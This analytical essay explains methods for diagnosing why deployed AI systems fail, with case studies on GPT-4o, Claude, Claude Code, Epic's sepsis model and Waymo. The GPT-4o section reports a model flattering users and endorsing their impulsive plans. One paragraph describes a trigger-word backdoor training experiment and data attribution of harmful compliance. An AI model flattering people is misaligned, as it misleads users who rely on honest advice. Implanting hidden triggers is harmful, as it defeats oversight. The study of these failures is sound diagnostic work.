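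*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* is the closest published model, but it covers credit scoring and starts at the third check. That is reasonable for loans because lenders record whether a borrower repaid. With a chatbot, a grader has to judge whether an answer counts as a failure, so the investigator has to check the grading first.

Faults in the surrounding software are also common enough to justify an early check. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 severe incidents at Microsoft and traced about 60% to the software that runs the models and 20% to infrastructure. But 74% of the incidents produced a server error, which an investigator would not mistake for misbehaviour by the model. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) cites a more relevant analysis of 705 failures reported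 by users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, which attributed 45.7% of the failures to the environment and infrastructure.

### Replaying and regrading

Suppose a developer tests a chat assistant on 2,000 conversations and finds that it ignores an earlier user instruction in five of them (0.25%). After release, it does so in 100 of 10,000 randomly sampled real conversations (1%).

The investigator first replays the whole sample of real conversations in the software used for the test, with the same version of the model. Replaying only the 100 failures can mislead. If the assistant fails on each of those conversations one time in ten, a single replay of each will produce only about ten failures, even if the test and deployment environments are identical. Replaying the whole sample avoids this problem because conversations that went well by luck the first time can now fail. Here the replay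 produces 104 failures, so the environment is not the main cause. If it had produced about 25, the investigator would have looked for a difference in settings, tools or servers.

A clean replay is weaker evidence for an agent that uses tools, because the files or web pages it worked with may have changed. Some faults are also intermittent. Anthropic reported that one of its 2025 bugs behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

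The investigator checks the grading next. The developer still has the 2,000 test replies, so the investigator has people recheck all of them without knowing the original verdicts. Rechecking only 400 of the replies that passed would be too few. By the rule of three, finding no missed failures among 400 would still allow a miss rate of up to 0.75%, enough to explain the whole gap between the failure rates in the test and in real use. The recheck again finds five failures. If it had found around 20, the search would have ended there, because the assistant would have been failing at the same rate in the test as in real use. The reviewers also confirm a sample of the failures from real use.

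Sometimes the test did not measure the behaviour. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that a known but unused check would have caught from failures that no available signal could reveal. Adding the check is enough in the first case, but the second requires a new kind of measurement, such as asking people to judge the outputs.

### Chance and the mix of conversations

If the true failure rate in the test had been 1%, the chance of finding five failures or fewer would have been

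$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{2000}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{2000-k} \approx 0.00007$$

or about 7 in 100,000. The exact 95% interval for the test rate runs from 0.08% to 0.58%. Chance alone is therefore a very poor explanation, assuming that the test conversations were independent. It remains poor if the developer tracks 20 behaviours and is investigating the one that rose most, since the chance of such a result somewhere among the 20 is still only about 1 in 700. A rate of 0.5% in use would have been different. A test of this size would find five failures or fewer about 7% of the time at that rate, so the investigator would have had little evidence of any change.

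Even a real change may be too small to matter. The credit-scoring framework requires a full investigation only when the whole confidence interval lies beyond a threshold set in advance, such as a 20% decline. If the interval includes the threshold, the bank monitors the model more often instead.

The investigator now looks for a difference between the conversations in the test and those in use, and finds one in their length.

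| Conversations | Share of test | Failures in test | 95% interval for test rate | Share in use | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 95% | 2 of 1,900 (0.11%) | 0.01% to 0.38% | 70% | 8 of 7,000 (0.11%) |
| Long | 5% | 3 of 100 (3.0%) | 0.6% to 8.5% | 30% | 92 of 3,000 (3.1%) |

Reweighting applies the test's failure rates to the mix of conversations in use:

$$0.70 \times \frac{2}{1900} + 0.30 \times \frac{3}{100} \approx 0.97\%$$

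The reweighted rate is almost exactly the rate in use, so the larger share of long conversations is enough to explain the rise. The close match is partly luck, however, because the test found only three failures in long conversations. Their true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, which would put the reweighted rate between about 0.3% and 2.6%. The developer had therefore tested too few long conversations to estimate their failure rate precisely, and they made up a smaller share of the test than of actual use. With the same 2,000 conversations in the right proportions, the test would have included 600 long ones and found about 19 or 20 failures in total.

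Choosing length after seeing the results also risks mistaking a coincidence for a cause. If length were irrelevant, there would be only about a 0.1% chance that at least three of the five test failures would occur in long conversations. But an investigator who tries 100 unrelated features has about an 11% chance of finding at least one that looks this convincing. The failures in use are fresh data for checking the pattern, and 92 of those 100 occurred in long conversations.

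Similar averages can hide larger changes in smaller groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, a small overall difference that could hide serious harm to some patients. The paper's method tests whether the model's performance has dropped by more than a set amount for any group above a minimum size, and only then looks for the variables responsible. Different kinds of shift can affect different groups, so one repair may not help them all.

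If reweighting had predicted only 0.4%, the investigator would have had to explain why the failure rate rose within the groups. The long conversations in use might have covered harder subjects, or the right answer to the same request might have changed. The second possibility deserves attention because *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that changes in the relation between inputs and answers cause most of the lost performance in many real datasets. DISDE can separate the two possibilities if the settings share enough inputs. For continuous monitoring, *WATCH* (2025) proposes running two alarms, one that responds only to changes in the inputs and one that also takes the correct answers into account. If only the second goes off, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed.

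Reweighting cannot help with a kind of conversation that the test left out entirely. The credit-scoring framework sets such groups aside and monitors them separately. It then uses a domain classifier to look for subtler changes in the inputs. In one of its simulations, the classifier scored 0.644, where 0.5 is chance, even though the inputs had the same distribution in both periods, so a score slightly above 0.5 does not prove a shift.

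### What training data would add

The investigator knows that the test had the wrong mix of conversations, but not why the assistant does badly on long ones. If 30% of its training conversations were long, the assistant learned a familiar task imperfectly, and the failure is not out-of-distribution. If only 0.5% were long, unfamiliarity is a plausible cause, though long conversations may simply be harder.

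Two experiments can narrow this down. In the first, the investigator draws 3,000 more long conversations from the source of the original test, and the assistant fails on 87 of them (2.9%). This confirms that the test's long conversations were about as hard as the real ones. A rate of 1% would have lowered the reweighted prediction to 0.37% and left most of the rise unexplained.

In the second, the developer retrains the assistant with 20,000 additional long conversations and, for comparison, trains another version with 20,000 additional short ones. On 3,000 new long conversations, the version trained on more long conversations fails 12 times (0.4%) and the other fails 90 times (3.0%). The additional long examples therefore remove about 87% of the failures, and extra training in general does not. If both versions had improved equally, the shortage of long examples would not have been the specific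 cause. If neither had improved, the developer would have needed to consider other causes, such as a limit on how much text the model can handle well.

The investigator still needs the training records after retraining, because more practice can also improve performance on a familiar task. The investigator can call the failure out-of-distribution only because long conversations were scarce in training and adding them largely fixed the problem.

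One retraining run of each kind may not be enough. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small language model three times, changing only the random seed, and rewarded it for responding to a trigger word with a nonsense word. The final models gave the nonsense word on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other examples had no effect.

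*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that retraining a large model to test individual examples is infeasible, so researchers have tried less computationally demanding ways to trace a behaviour to its source, with mixed results. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a method that identified training examples behind OLMo 2 7B's compliance with certain harmful requests. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), filtering out 30,000 examples eliminated 63% of that behaviour, but filtering out 60,000 with the same method did not reduce flattery in a different experiment. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that removing the highest-scored examples often worked less well than removing examples at random. Nautiyal found a possible reason for false confidence in methods that use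 gradients, the adjustments a model makes in training. Ranking training steps by the size of the adjustment alone, without reference to the behaviour, did at least as well as the best targeted method in two of three runs.

These methods are also poorly suited to finding a gap in the training data. They search for examples that caused the misbehavior, but the assistant's problem came from missing examples. If a search finds no harmful examples, the data may have a gap, or the cause may be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

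### When there is only one incident

An investigator often has to explain a single serious incident, with no failure rate to compare. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields for such cases. They look for three kinds of cause: system factors, such as training data and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as an unclear request or a faulty tool; and "cognitive errors", meaning visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They use this last term to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

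In one of the assistant's failures, the system factor might be the lack of long training conversations, the contextual factor might be an instruction given 60 messages earlier, and the cognitive error might be a failure to observe it. The investigator needs a log of the exact text that reached the model, because if the surrounding software cut off the early messages, the model never received the instruction and the case belongs under environment mismatch.

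The framework's main categories cover why an agent failed, but not why its developers did not know. Ezell and colleagues do recommend that developers keep their evaluation methods and results for investigators, which would allow the second and third checks. They also note that a label can be too broad to be useful. For example, two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle might both be labeled "distribution shift", although in one the car braked unexpectedly and in the other it misidentified a stop sign.

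Official reporting forms call for different amounts of detail about causes, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. The European Commission's draft template calls for only a likely cause at first and leaves the definitive one to a final report. The OECD's form separates direct causes from contributing factors, which suits failures with more than one explanation. Another scheme marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". In the example, unfamiliarity would have been a potential cause until the retraining experiment.

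### What blocks a diagnosis

Missing records are the most basic obstacle. To reproduce an incident, an investigator needs the full inputs and outputs, the exact versions of the model and its software, settings such as output randomness, and the state of any tools. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Slow detection makes the problem worse. In 150 incidents that Paul and Nandy examined, failures that triggered no alarm took 4.2 days on average to detect, and some took well over a week, compared with an average of 12 minutes for crashes. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when agents handle users' money.

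Privacy rules can prevent investigators from reading existing records. In Anthropic's 2025 investigation, privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Investigators need a conversation's text to replay it, but they can reweight by length using only counts, which an automated system can produce without showing anyone what users wrote. A developer can also run the original test on the live servers, which may reveal an environment fault without using any private conversations.

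When several changes overlap, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a problem. In the spring of 2026, three changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the combined effect as looking like "broad, inconsistent degradation". An investigator who has records of who received each change, and when, can compare affected and unaffected users. If the changes overlap completely, the developer has to test them separately and together. Incident statistics often leave out the contributions of multiple causes. For example, when an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues counted only the first one mentioned in its summary.

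Outsiders face all these obstacles and usually lack the training data too. Which checks they can run depends on what the developer publishes. If the developer publishes "five of 2,000" instead of "0.25%", outsiders who have a rate from real use can run the third check. They can run the fourth if the developer breaks the results down by length and they know the mix of lengths in real use.

Outsiders who make forecasts from WildChat's public conversations also usually cannot see the models' written reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others, probably because WildChat contains few conversations involving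 agents. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators secure access to the model itself, either on the developer's premises or through a special interface.

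## What caused the best-documented failures?

Five failures are public in enough detail for outsiders to try some of these checks. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the main accounts of three, all involving their own products. Independent researchers documented the fourth, in a tool that predicts sepsis in hospitals. Recall filings and statements to the press are the main record of the fifth, in which Waymo's driverless cars entered freeway construction zones.

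### GPT-4o's flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was clearly more sycophantic than the one before. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By April 27, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

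OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that the update had passed. Staff ran the model on sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Experts also talked to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of users who had a different version.

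The question sets generally gave good results, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the favourable figures, despite the experts' impressions.

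This evidence points to faulty evaluation, specifically faulty scoring. The A/B test used real users with their own requests, so its mix of conversations was probably close to the mix after release. But such a test counts a flattering answer as a success if it earns a thumbs-up. Training had the same weakness, because the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A model trained to win users' approval will probably win it in the test too, so the favourable result was poor evidence that the answers were good for users.

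A change in tasks may have made the consequences worse. OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not treated as a priority. Flattery does more damage in a conversation about leaving a marriage than in one about a spreadsheet. But the growth in personal advice cannot explain the timing. Users' requests can hardly have changed much within a few days. The model's replies changed with the update, and the earlier version still gave more balanced replies.

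Unfamiliar requests could still have influenced where the flattery was worst. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the rate of sycophancy in personal-advice conversations with the rate in other conversations, for both versions of the model. It has not published such a comparison. It also has not reported regrading the replies from its own tests for sycophancy, which would show whether the behaviour was already present in them.

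It is also unclear which part of the update did the most harm. OpenAI had combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. Testing changes one at a time cannot reveal such an interaction. Retraining the model with one change left out at a time could, but OpenAI doesn't mention doing this in its account.

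### Servers that changed Claude's answers

The routing error that sent some of Claude Sonnet 4's requests to the wrong servers in August 2025 was one of three overlapping faults. Anthropic introduced the other two on August 25. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a question asked in English might get a reply containing Thai or Chinese characters. The third fault, in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip), sometimes dropped the most likely next token from consideration. Engineers had unknowingly hidden this fault in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause.

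The evidence for environment mismatch is strong here. Anthropic's engineers isolated the compiler fault in a short piece of code that gave wrong results on the affected chips and correct results on ordinary processors. The faults also depended on where a request went. Misrouting reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults did not affect either service. Anthropic did not publish complaint rates for each service, so readers cannot check whether complaints were more common where the faults were more common.

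Ordinary benchmarks had little chance of detecting the routing error in its first weeks. A fault that affects 0.8% of single-request test cases can lower a score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if the test runs on the faulty servers and every affected case fails. With 1,000 cases and a success rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 2.5 points. Even in the worst hour, the score would have fallen by only 1.6 points if the fault had spoiled one in ten of the affected requests.

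Some users were affected much more than average, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common, and complaints rose sharply that day. The company did not immediately connect the complaints to the change.

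The software faults caused the bad answers, and insensitive tests delayed the discovery of those faults. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 and undid the change there only as a precaution, so it is uncertain whether the fault affected that model. The company also did not publish how much worse the answers to affected requests were.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began again in March 2026. Anthropic traced them to three changes in the product around the models, and found that the models themselves and the API other developers use were working normally. Anthropic announced the three changes together, but they are different kinds of failure.

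On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium because long waits had made the program look frozen. Anthropic knew from its own tests that, for most tasks, the results would be slightly worse and the waits much shorter. Users said that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The tests may have measured the loss correctly while the company misjudged how much users would mind. Or users' tasks may have been harder than the test tasks and suffered more from the change. Anthropic's report doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

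The second change, on March 26, applied to sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude lost its record of why it had made earlier choices. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful and repeated itself. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff.

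Anthropic missed the bug partly because its internal environment differed from the one its users had. An unrelated experiment on internal servers made the bug hard to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

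The mix of sessions probably mattered too. Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the report, counted 11 such sessions then open and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones. One programmer's habits aren't enough to establish how common idle sessions are, but Anthropic could check its usage records. If they are common, its tests left out an ordinary part of the deployment distribution.

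The third change, made on April 16, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran showed a decline. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

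This was an evaluation methodology failure, because the tests covered too few kinds of work. Nothing in this account suggests that the tested software differed from the released software. The 3% figure is somewhat uncertain, since it comes from one evaluation among several and Anthropic gives neither the number of cases nor an error bar. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but their results were not independent if both models answered the same questions.

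Outsiders have partly corroborated the report. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had become less likely to study code before editing it and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both changes are consistent with a lower effort setting and lost reasoning, but they could have other causes.

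Some users doubt Anthropic's list of three faults is complete. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions, and quoted one who did not trust the explanation. InfoQ mentions two complaints that Anthropic's report does not address. One user said the length instructions were still present after the company announced their removal, and others said Claude Code was passing more work than they expected to a cheaper model. There could be a fourth fault. The most useful further evidence would be failure rates on the same tasks before March 4, during the trouble and after April 20, which Anthropic has not published.

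### Epic's sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

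Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 and called this "substantially worse" than the developer's figures. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the study.

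Epic and the researchers disagreed about what to count as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise because it relied on billing codes alone. A billing code can record that a patient had sepsis during a stay without recording when it started, so a model can get credit for a warning that arrives after doctors have begun treatment.

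The timing of this model's predictions was a serious problem because it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who already suspected sepsis would often have ordered them, so a high score could reflect the doctors' suspicion, much as surgical ink indicated the diagnosis in the skin-cancer images. In an evaluation limited to predictions made before treatment, the model's AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.62 without that restriction.

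Later studies changed some of the relevant conditions and kept others the same. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. All four used the second version of Epic's model, while the first version still produced scores in the background. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covered the second version's performance on 198,494 encounters in one system, Mass General Brigham.

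| What changed | What stayed the same | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of sepsis (Dutta and colleagues) | Model and patients | 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three definitions |
| Health system (Wong and colleagues) | Definition and basic model design | 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four systems |
| Part of the hospital (Dutta and colleagues) | Model and definition | 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards, 0.76 in intensive care |
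| Version of the model (Wong and colleagues) | Patients and definition | 0.65 to 0.84 for the first, 0.82 to 0.92 for the second |

Changing the definition alone moved the score by nine points, about as much as the difference between the best and worst health systems. A dispute over definitions can therefore produce a large gap between a vendor's figure and an outsider's. But this doesn't justify subtracting nine points from the original disagreement, because the Michigan researchers used a definition based on the one that proved most favourable to the second version, and the first version still did badly under it.

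Comparing the two versions is more informative. Wong and colleagues used one clinical definition throughout, and the first version scored only 0.65 at its worst site. On the same patients, the second version scored at least 0.82. The choice of definition therefore doesn't fully explain the first version's low score at that site.

Differences between hospitals also contributed to the failure. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. This could be an out-of-distribution failure if the original training data contained few such patients. But these patients may also be harder for any model to rank by risk, as Dutta and colleagues say of intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill.

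On this evidence, the first version's evaluation was faulty, because Epic had tested it against billing codes and it relied on an input that depended on doctors' suspicions. Differences between hospitals probably contributed too, but nobody has measured how much of the original shortfall came from each cause. Scoring the Michigan patients under Epic's own definition as well would help, because it would change the grading without changing the patients.

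The repair doesn't show what caused the original failure either, because Epic changed several things at once. The second version is a different kind of model and learns from a clinical definition of sepsis. Each health system can also train it on its own patients, as all those in both studies had done. Dutta and colleagues suggest that this local training may explain why the model performed as well as Epic had reported, but without results for a version that lacked it, we don't know whether or how much it helped.

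The second version performs better, but with large qualifications. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it at three sites, in line with the independent results. But with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would occur within 12 hours. Epic also advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and following this advice excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases from the study.

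Wong and colleagues also warn that live alerts may have made the second version look more accurate than it was. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores from staff, and still found an AUROC of 0.89. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

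### Waymo and the closed lanes

On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it. Waymo said the construction-zone entries had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

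NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that Waymo submitted to the federal road-safety regulator, lists 13 similar incidents from that spring. In April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo updated its software in June and began returning to freeways on June 25. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying that the November incidents happened despite those corrections.

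Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank in both the June 17 version and the updated July 2 version. In its description of the defect, Waymo wrote that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car might fail to recognise a zone because the signs and cones are arranged in an unfamiliar way. Wrong priorities could produce the same result even in a car that had recognised the zone, and more examples of construction zones might not help.

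The June update addressed both. It improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff help more. The entries continued, so at least one cause remained or a new one had appeared. Even if they had stopped, outsiders could not have told which measure had worked.

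The timing is compatible with unfamiliarity. Waymo had offered the public freeway rides only since late 2025, so its training data may have contained few freeway closures. But a larger freeway service would also encounter more closures, so incidents would increase even if the failure rate stayed constant. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company has called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* includes a company statement that attributes the closed-lane problem to "unusual circumstances". Neither description helps to choose between the two explanations, because a situation can be unusual on the road and still be well represented in training.

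Nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate, because the number of closures the cars handled correctly is not public. The incidents are also not independent, because cars that meet the same closure tend to make the same mistake. The 16 entries (13 in the spring and three on November 5) happened on only four dates, so they may amount to only a handful of separate failures.

Waymo's general safety record has little bearing on this problem. Potter cites the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure is an average over all kinds of driving and doesn't count entries that cause no collision.

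Waymo filed two more recalls later in November. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that one was filed after cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and that it had no final remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

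The problem returned, so whatever evidence supported the June decision to resume freeway rides was not enough. The public record does not show whether Waymo had tested too few closures, scored the tests badly or tested closures unlike the ones in November. The DMV wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones before it lifts the ban. The cause would be much easier to diagnose with the June test results and details of how many closures, and what kinds, that proof covers.

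### How often each cause appears

| Case | Environment mismatch | Evaluation methodology failure | Mix of cases differed between test and use | Out-of-distribution failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No sign of it | Well supported | Not needed to explain the change | Untested |
| Claude's servers | Well supported | Well supported | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Claude Code | Supported for the idle-session bug | Supported for the length instruction | Likely for idle sessions | No sign of it |
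| Epic, first version | Not reported | Well supported | Likely | Possible |
| Waymo | Not reported | Possible | Possible | Possible |

There is good evidence of faulty testing in four of the five cases, and of environment mismatch in two. Calculator hacking would be another example of mismatch, because the simulation's software probably accounted for most of the forecasting error. No case has a confirmed out-of-distribution failure.

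These counts are weak evidence of how common each cause is, because companies choose which failures to explain. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure and was doing so because of the scope and complexity of the problem. An explanation that doesn't fault the model may also be easier to publish. The Epic and Waymo cases, by contrast, became public through outside researchers and regulators, and they are the two in which unfamiliarity remains a serious possibility.

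Some causes are also much easier to prove than others. Engineers can often confirm a software fault within days by undoing a change and seeing whether the problem stops. Confirming a gap in training usually means retraining the model. Unfamiliar tasks could therefore cause many failures but rarely be identified as the cause in published reports.

Even if the five cases had been a random sample, they would be far too few to show that a cause is rare. By the exact bound for a clean test, a cause with no confirmed example among five failures could still be behind as many as 45% of all failures, at 95% confidence.

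## Does every unexpected failure show that the evaluation failed?

Burden would count all five of those failures against the evaluation process, whatever their causes, because developers released systems whose behaviour they had not foreseen. On this view, an investigator would not need to run any of the checks described above to conclude that the evaluation had failed.

### From prediction to failure

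The claim depends on a view of what evaluation is for. People evaluate a system to find out whether it suits its purpose, and Burden points out that this is a question about the future. Universities use admission tests because they expect the scores to predict how applicants will do as students. In the same way, developers who judge a system fit for purpose are predicting that it will perform acceptably on tasks it has yet to meet. The argument then runs as follows:

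1. Evaluation exists to predict how a system will behave in use.
2. Developers who deploy a system as fit for purpose predict that it will behave acceptably.
3. The system behaved unacceptably, and its developers had not predicted that it would.
4. The evaluation process therefore failed, whatever the cause of the behaviour.

On this argument, unfamiliar tasks do not excuse a failure, because developers who blame them admit that they released the system into conditions where they could not predict its behaviour. Burden adds that the problem grows as systems become more general, since people then use them for more tasks that training did not cover.

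The first step is true of any evidence that developers use to justify a release, but less true of testing as a whole. Researchers also use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, which Burden accepts as useful. A stress test can also reveal a weakness without showing how often it will cause trouble.

The second and third steps are less secure, because they can refer either to a single failure or to a failure rate. Developers who call a system fit for purpose normally predict that failures will be rare enough to be acceptable, and one failure doesn't contradict that. Many failures of a system that works exactly as forecast are "unexpected" in the sense that nobody foresaw those particular failures. If "unexpected" instead means that failures are more frequent than the evaluation implied, or of a different kind, the conclusion does follow, but almost by definition, because the word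 then just means that the prediction was wrong.

### Objections and replies

Suppose that developers test a chat assistant on 10,000 representative conversations, find ten failures, and report a failure rate of 0.1% with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. In its first million conversations, the assistant fails 1,100 times. Each failure may surprise the user who encounters it, but the rate is 0.11%, close to the forecast. Burden could fairly reply that the claim doesn't apply here because the assistant's behaviour was predictable, but would then be conceding that a failure alone doesn't show that an evaluation failed.

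How much a single failure shows depends on the claimed failure rate and the number of uses. Suppose a developer claims a rate of one in a million, and the uses are independent. If the claim is true, the chance of a failure within the first ten uses is only about one in 100,000, so a failure that early makes the claim very hard to believe. One failure in three million uses is no evidence against the claim, because the claimed rate gives a 95% chance of at least one failure by then.

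Evaluators can also make a correct forecast that their managers ignore. If testers report that a system will make a dangerous error in one of every hundred uses, and managers release it anyway, the errors confirm the evaluation. Burden refers to the evaluation process, though, which one can take to include how a company acts on the results. On that reading, OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' misgivings would count as an evaluation failure. But the claim would then be less informative, because a company couldn't tell from it whether to improve its tests or act on their results.

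The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code for general-purpose AI requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. An investigator who knows who held each one can more easily tell whether the forecast was wrong or someone set aside a correct one.

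Burden notes that the number of test cases needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If mazes vary in six respects, with ten settings for each, there are a million combinations. If they vary in eight, there are 100 million. When no feasible test could have revealed a failure, it seems unfair to say that the evaluators did their job badly.

Evaluators can still report what they could not rule out. After 1,000 clean cases, they can say that the failure rate may be as high as 0.3%. A true rate of 0.2% would be consistent with that report, but it would disprove a claim that the system never fails. Burden also recommends measuring what a system can handle, such as the largest maze that it reliably solves, instead of its average score. That result should hold even if the mix of mazes changes, and users can see where the prediction stops applying.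 However, evaluators need to understand in detail what makes a task difficult, which they rarely do for open-ended tasks.

Sometimes a system changes after its developer approves it. The idle-session bug in Claude Code, for example, came from a later change to the software around the model, which earlier tests could not have covered. Burden's claim is still partly right, because developers can test each software change as a new release. Changes in how people use a system are harder to deal with, since they happen without any decision by the developer. Developers can only say which uses the evaluation covered, watch for others, and test again when those become common.

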